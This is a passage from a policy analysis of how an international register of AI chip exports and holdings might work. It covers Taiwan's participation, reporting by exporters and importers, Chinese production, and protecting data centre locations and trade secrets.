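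Governments have not strictly needed UN membership to report to the Register. By 2001, 150 governments had taken part, including three that were not members. Switzerland, which joined the UN in 2002, was probably one of the three. But nobody disputed that Switzerland was a state, and China would be very unlikely to accept a report from Taiwan on the same basis.

A register outside the UN could include Taiwan as the World Trade Organization does. Taiwan has been a member alongside China since 2002, under the name "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". China agreed to this for trade but might refuse it for a security-related data exchange.

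Other countries could also name Taiwan as the place where a chip was made, even if Taiwan reported nothing. China's customs statistics include imports from Taiwan, under a label that presents it as part of China. China protested in the 1990s about weapons going to Taiwan, but it may object less to an entry that only records where a chip came from.

The least controversial option would be to leave Taiwan's government out and collect the figures from chip designers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon know how many chips TSMC makes for them. But this would lose the best check on their figures, TSMC's own output, and miss designers who hide their orders. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, and Huawei would not have reported those.

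### Exporters or both sides, states or companies

Having only exporters report would be simpler, and exporters have reported to the Register more reliably than importers. Bromley and Wezeman found that eight of the ten largest arms exporters had reported for 2018, compared with three of the ten largest importers.

The whole record would be vulnerable because it would depend on a few exporters, and the largest has just left the Register. An exporter may also know only the declared destination, as Ukraine did, or claimed to, when it reported exporting tanks to Kenya. The American government's own records of chip exports to the Gulf may be becoming less complete. The July 2026 rule put the Emirates in the same export group as close American allies and exempted eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, from licences for their data centres there. If one of the eight sent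 racks from Mexico to Abu Dhabi today, the American government might have no routine record of the shipment, unless the rule has reporting conditions.

Importers can report whether the chips arrived and where they were installed, which exporters can't know. For their figures to match, both sides would need to use the same date for each transfer, but the Register lets each government choose its own. For chips, both could use the date of arrival in the host country.

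A workable division would have exporters report shipments and host governments confirm arrivals. The Gulf states already do something like this, but the information goes to the United States and not to the Emirates' neighbours. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that the United States let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". An American export control officer stationed in the Emirates also works with local officials against smuggling.

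Companies have better data than governments. Microsoft could state its stock in the Emirates because it runs the data centres, while RUSI judges that most governments don't know in detail which cloud infrastructure their critical services depend on, or where it is. But a company that reports voluntarily chooses when to report and in what unit. Microsoft gave one total in A100-equivalents for a mixture of A100s, H100s and H200s, so outsiders can't work out how many of each it had. Governments can demand a common format and punish false reports.

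Companies and their host countries would strongly resist reporting to a foreign government. Under the American draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026, buyers of more than 1,000 GB300s would probably have had to disclose the data centre's purpose, business model and tenants, and the design of the AI models. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that a cloud company would have to choose between losing its chip supply and losing its customers' trust. They cited Nscale, a British company that plans to supply Microsoft with computing from 200,000 GB300s in Europe. American officials could have examined every site. The researchers share China's interest in making American rules look intrusive, but a European government might well make the same complaint.

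A register could avoid most of this by asking each company to report to the government of the country where its chips are. That government would check the figures and pass on totals, without needing to know anything about models or business plans. This would not work where the host government has agreed not to inspect the servers. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval, and EnterpriseAM reports that the Emirates is prominent in discussions about similar "digital embassies". There, the government that controls the servers would have to report them.

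### Chips made and used in China

A register of transfers would record the Emirates' chips in detail but omit those that China makes for its own data centres, just as the Register omits tanks that countries make for their own use.

The quantities are large and uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports that September put Huawei's 2026 production target at about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C. Since a 910C has roughly three-quarters of an H100's TPP, reaching the target would add about 450,000 H100-equivalents by that measure, more than three times what G42 may buy under its 2025 approval. China's official statistics don't list AI chips separately. They combine integrated circuits of every kind, more than 450 billion of them in 2024.

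Some of these chips contain processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. Each 910C has two dies, so two million TSMC dies would be enough for about a million chips, if Huawei had enough memory and every die worked. An accurate return would list those dies as imports from Taiwan, but neither Huawei nor the Chinese government has any reason to report them, since doing so would confirm the allegations.

There are also Chinese chips and servers abroad. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and RUSI describes a small but growing presence of Alibaba and other Chinese companies in the Gulf. A register based on title would leave out their equipment, as it would leave out Microsoft's.

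The obvious remedy is to ask states to report holdings and domestic production as well as transfers. The best argument for this is a complaint that importing states have made about the Register. If states reported only transfers, importers would disclose everything and the two leading AI powers much less. The United States would benefit from this gap too, once TSMC's factory in Arizona makes chips that never leave the country. The argument against is that few governments have given the UN these figures for their weapons, and China's has not.

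A chip register would have one advantage over an arms register, because most AI chips come from a few companies that sell to commercial customers, while weapons factories answer to defence ministries. A government could report how many chips its factories delivered to domestic buyers without giving any data centre's location. But China would still be disclosing how far it has overcome American export controls, which is probably what it most wants to keep secret.

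### Trade secrets and the risk of exposing sites

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. RUSI attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, but Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed it had attacked the site for helping American intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war*, points out that data centres have physical addresses that drones can hit.

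In April Iran's armed forces published a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map of what they said was the site of Stargate UAE. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who confirmed that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Its location had not been public until then. The Emirates now plans to spread later phases over several places and is considering underground sites and data centres inside mountains.

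These attacks are a strong argument against publishing locations but a weaker one against a register, because Iran found its targets without a register. Epoch AI tracks Stargate UAE's construction on a public page with satellite images, and an attacker would learn less from a national total than from that page.

Information about users is more dangerous. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used the data centres it hit. Iran would have learned this from a list of tenants. Such a list would do little to protect purely civilian data centres, even though the laws of war forbid attacks on civilian sites. Work moves between sites too easily for an enemy to trust the list, and armed forces would have good reason to keep their names off it.

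Trade secrets need a different kind of protection. A company's competitors would like to know how many chips it has ordered and when they will arrive. A country total can reveal this if one company owns most of the chips there. Statistics offices often withhold a figure when fewer than three companies contribute to it, and a chip register could do the same.

| Option | What it protects | Main drawback |
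|---|---|---|
| Public totals by country | Locations and tenants | May reveal one company's stock where there are few owners |
| Public data after a delay of a year or more | Companies' buying plans | Buildings stay where they are, and old figures reassure less |
| Full data for participating governments only | Trade secrets, if nobody leaks them | Researchers can't check the figures; a government may use them to choose targets |
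| Full data for a neutral secretariat, which publishes only whether the two sides' figures agree | Almost everything | Governments must trust the secretariat, and learn little about quantities |

All of these except the last have some precedent in arms reporting. The Register lets states ask the UN not to publish their holdings and production figures. The European exchange of arms trade data under the OSCE was confidential from 1997 until 2016, when its members agreed to publish it, so a closed system can open later. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, more members have been restricting their reports. Secrecy cannot always be the reason, since Bromley and Wezeman found that Cyprus, Greece and Lithuania restricted their treaty reports for 2018 but sent public ones to the Register and the OSCE.

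For chips, the best compromise would probably be to publish annual totals by country and give the details only to participating governments. The details should include model and owner but not addresses. Governments that want to verify a limit would need the addresses, and could exchange them under a separate agreement, as the superpowers did with their missile bases.

### All states or the major holders

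Most countries have no large AI data centre, so if a chip register asked 193 governments to report every year, those with nothing to declare would probably stop reporting, as happened with the UN Register.

The alternative is to start with the few states that matter most. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join later, and expect the two could attract nearly everyone else. They also warn that if only these two restricted their AI development, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. That risk is smaller for an exchange of information, because it can be useful to two rivals even if nobody else takes part.

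The Register's founders invited every country to report. A smaller group would leave out countries that smugglers use as staging posts, and it could quickly become outdated. For example, the Emirates had no data centre as large as Stargate UAE's first phase when the companies announced the project. That phase was to have about 100,000 GB300s, according to an estimate in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). This is nearly 380,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per cent of the 15 million that Epoch AI counts as sold worldwide.

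Governments could require every country with at least one per cent of the world's AI computing power to report its holdings, instead of listing countries by name. The threshold would now be about 150,000 H100-equivalents. G42's 35,000 GB300s would fall just below it, and Stargate UAE's first phase would put the UAE well above it. Exporters would still report shipments to countries below the threshold, so small countries would not need to send nil returns.

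### What each government would gain or lose

The United States would gain China's own figure for the chips it makes, which Washington can now only estimate. In exchange it would disclose the size of its lead, which is already fairly well known because American companies announce their data centres and researchers track their purchases. It would gain little from export reporting because it already has much of the data. The United States therefore has an interest in a register that includes holdings, but very little in one that covers only transfers.

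China's interests are nearly the opposite. It would like to know how many chips American companies are placing in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, and a register of transfers based on location would show that while leaving out Chinese production. An accurate figure for its holdings would be awkward because it would have to include smuggled Nvidia chips, which may make up a third of its AI computing power. China could hide the smuggled chips by reporting a single total without models, but the American government would have little reason to believe it. China has also been suspicious of anything that looks like tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could reveal its location or be shut down from abroad.

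If a register admitted Taiwan in any form, Taiwan would gain recognition of its role but risk Chinese retaliation against its companies. Other governments' reports would reveal much of its trade even if it stayed out.

A good record could help the Emirates keep its privileged access to American chips. June Park, a political economist in Singapore, told EnterpriseAM that the country's compliance "may seem more legible to Washington" than Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia has more to gain, because it depends on a licence that the United States can revoke, and a public account of where its chips are would help it argue for keeping the licence. But it has never reported to the Register, and both countries now have a new reason to avoid drawing attention to their data centres. A public total would also show how many of the chips on their soil belong to American companies, which would be unwelcome to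 governments that present them as a national achievement.

Mexico and Malaysia would do a lot of paperwork for chips that other countries own or use. Malaysia already plans to make data centres disclose their imports, so reporting would take little extra effort. Mexico would have to collect figures from foreign assemblers and would get little in return, unless the United States made reporting a condition of the trade.
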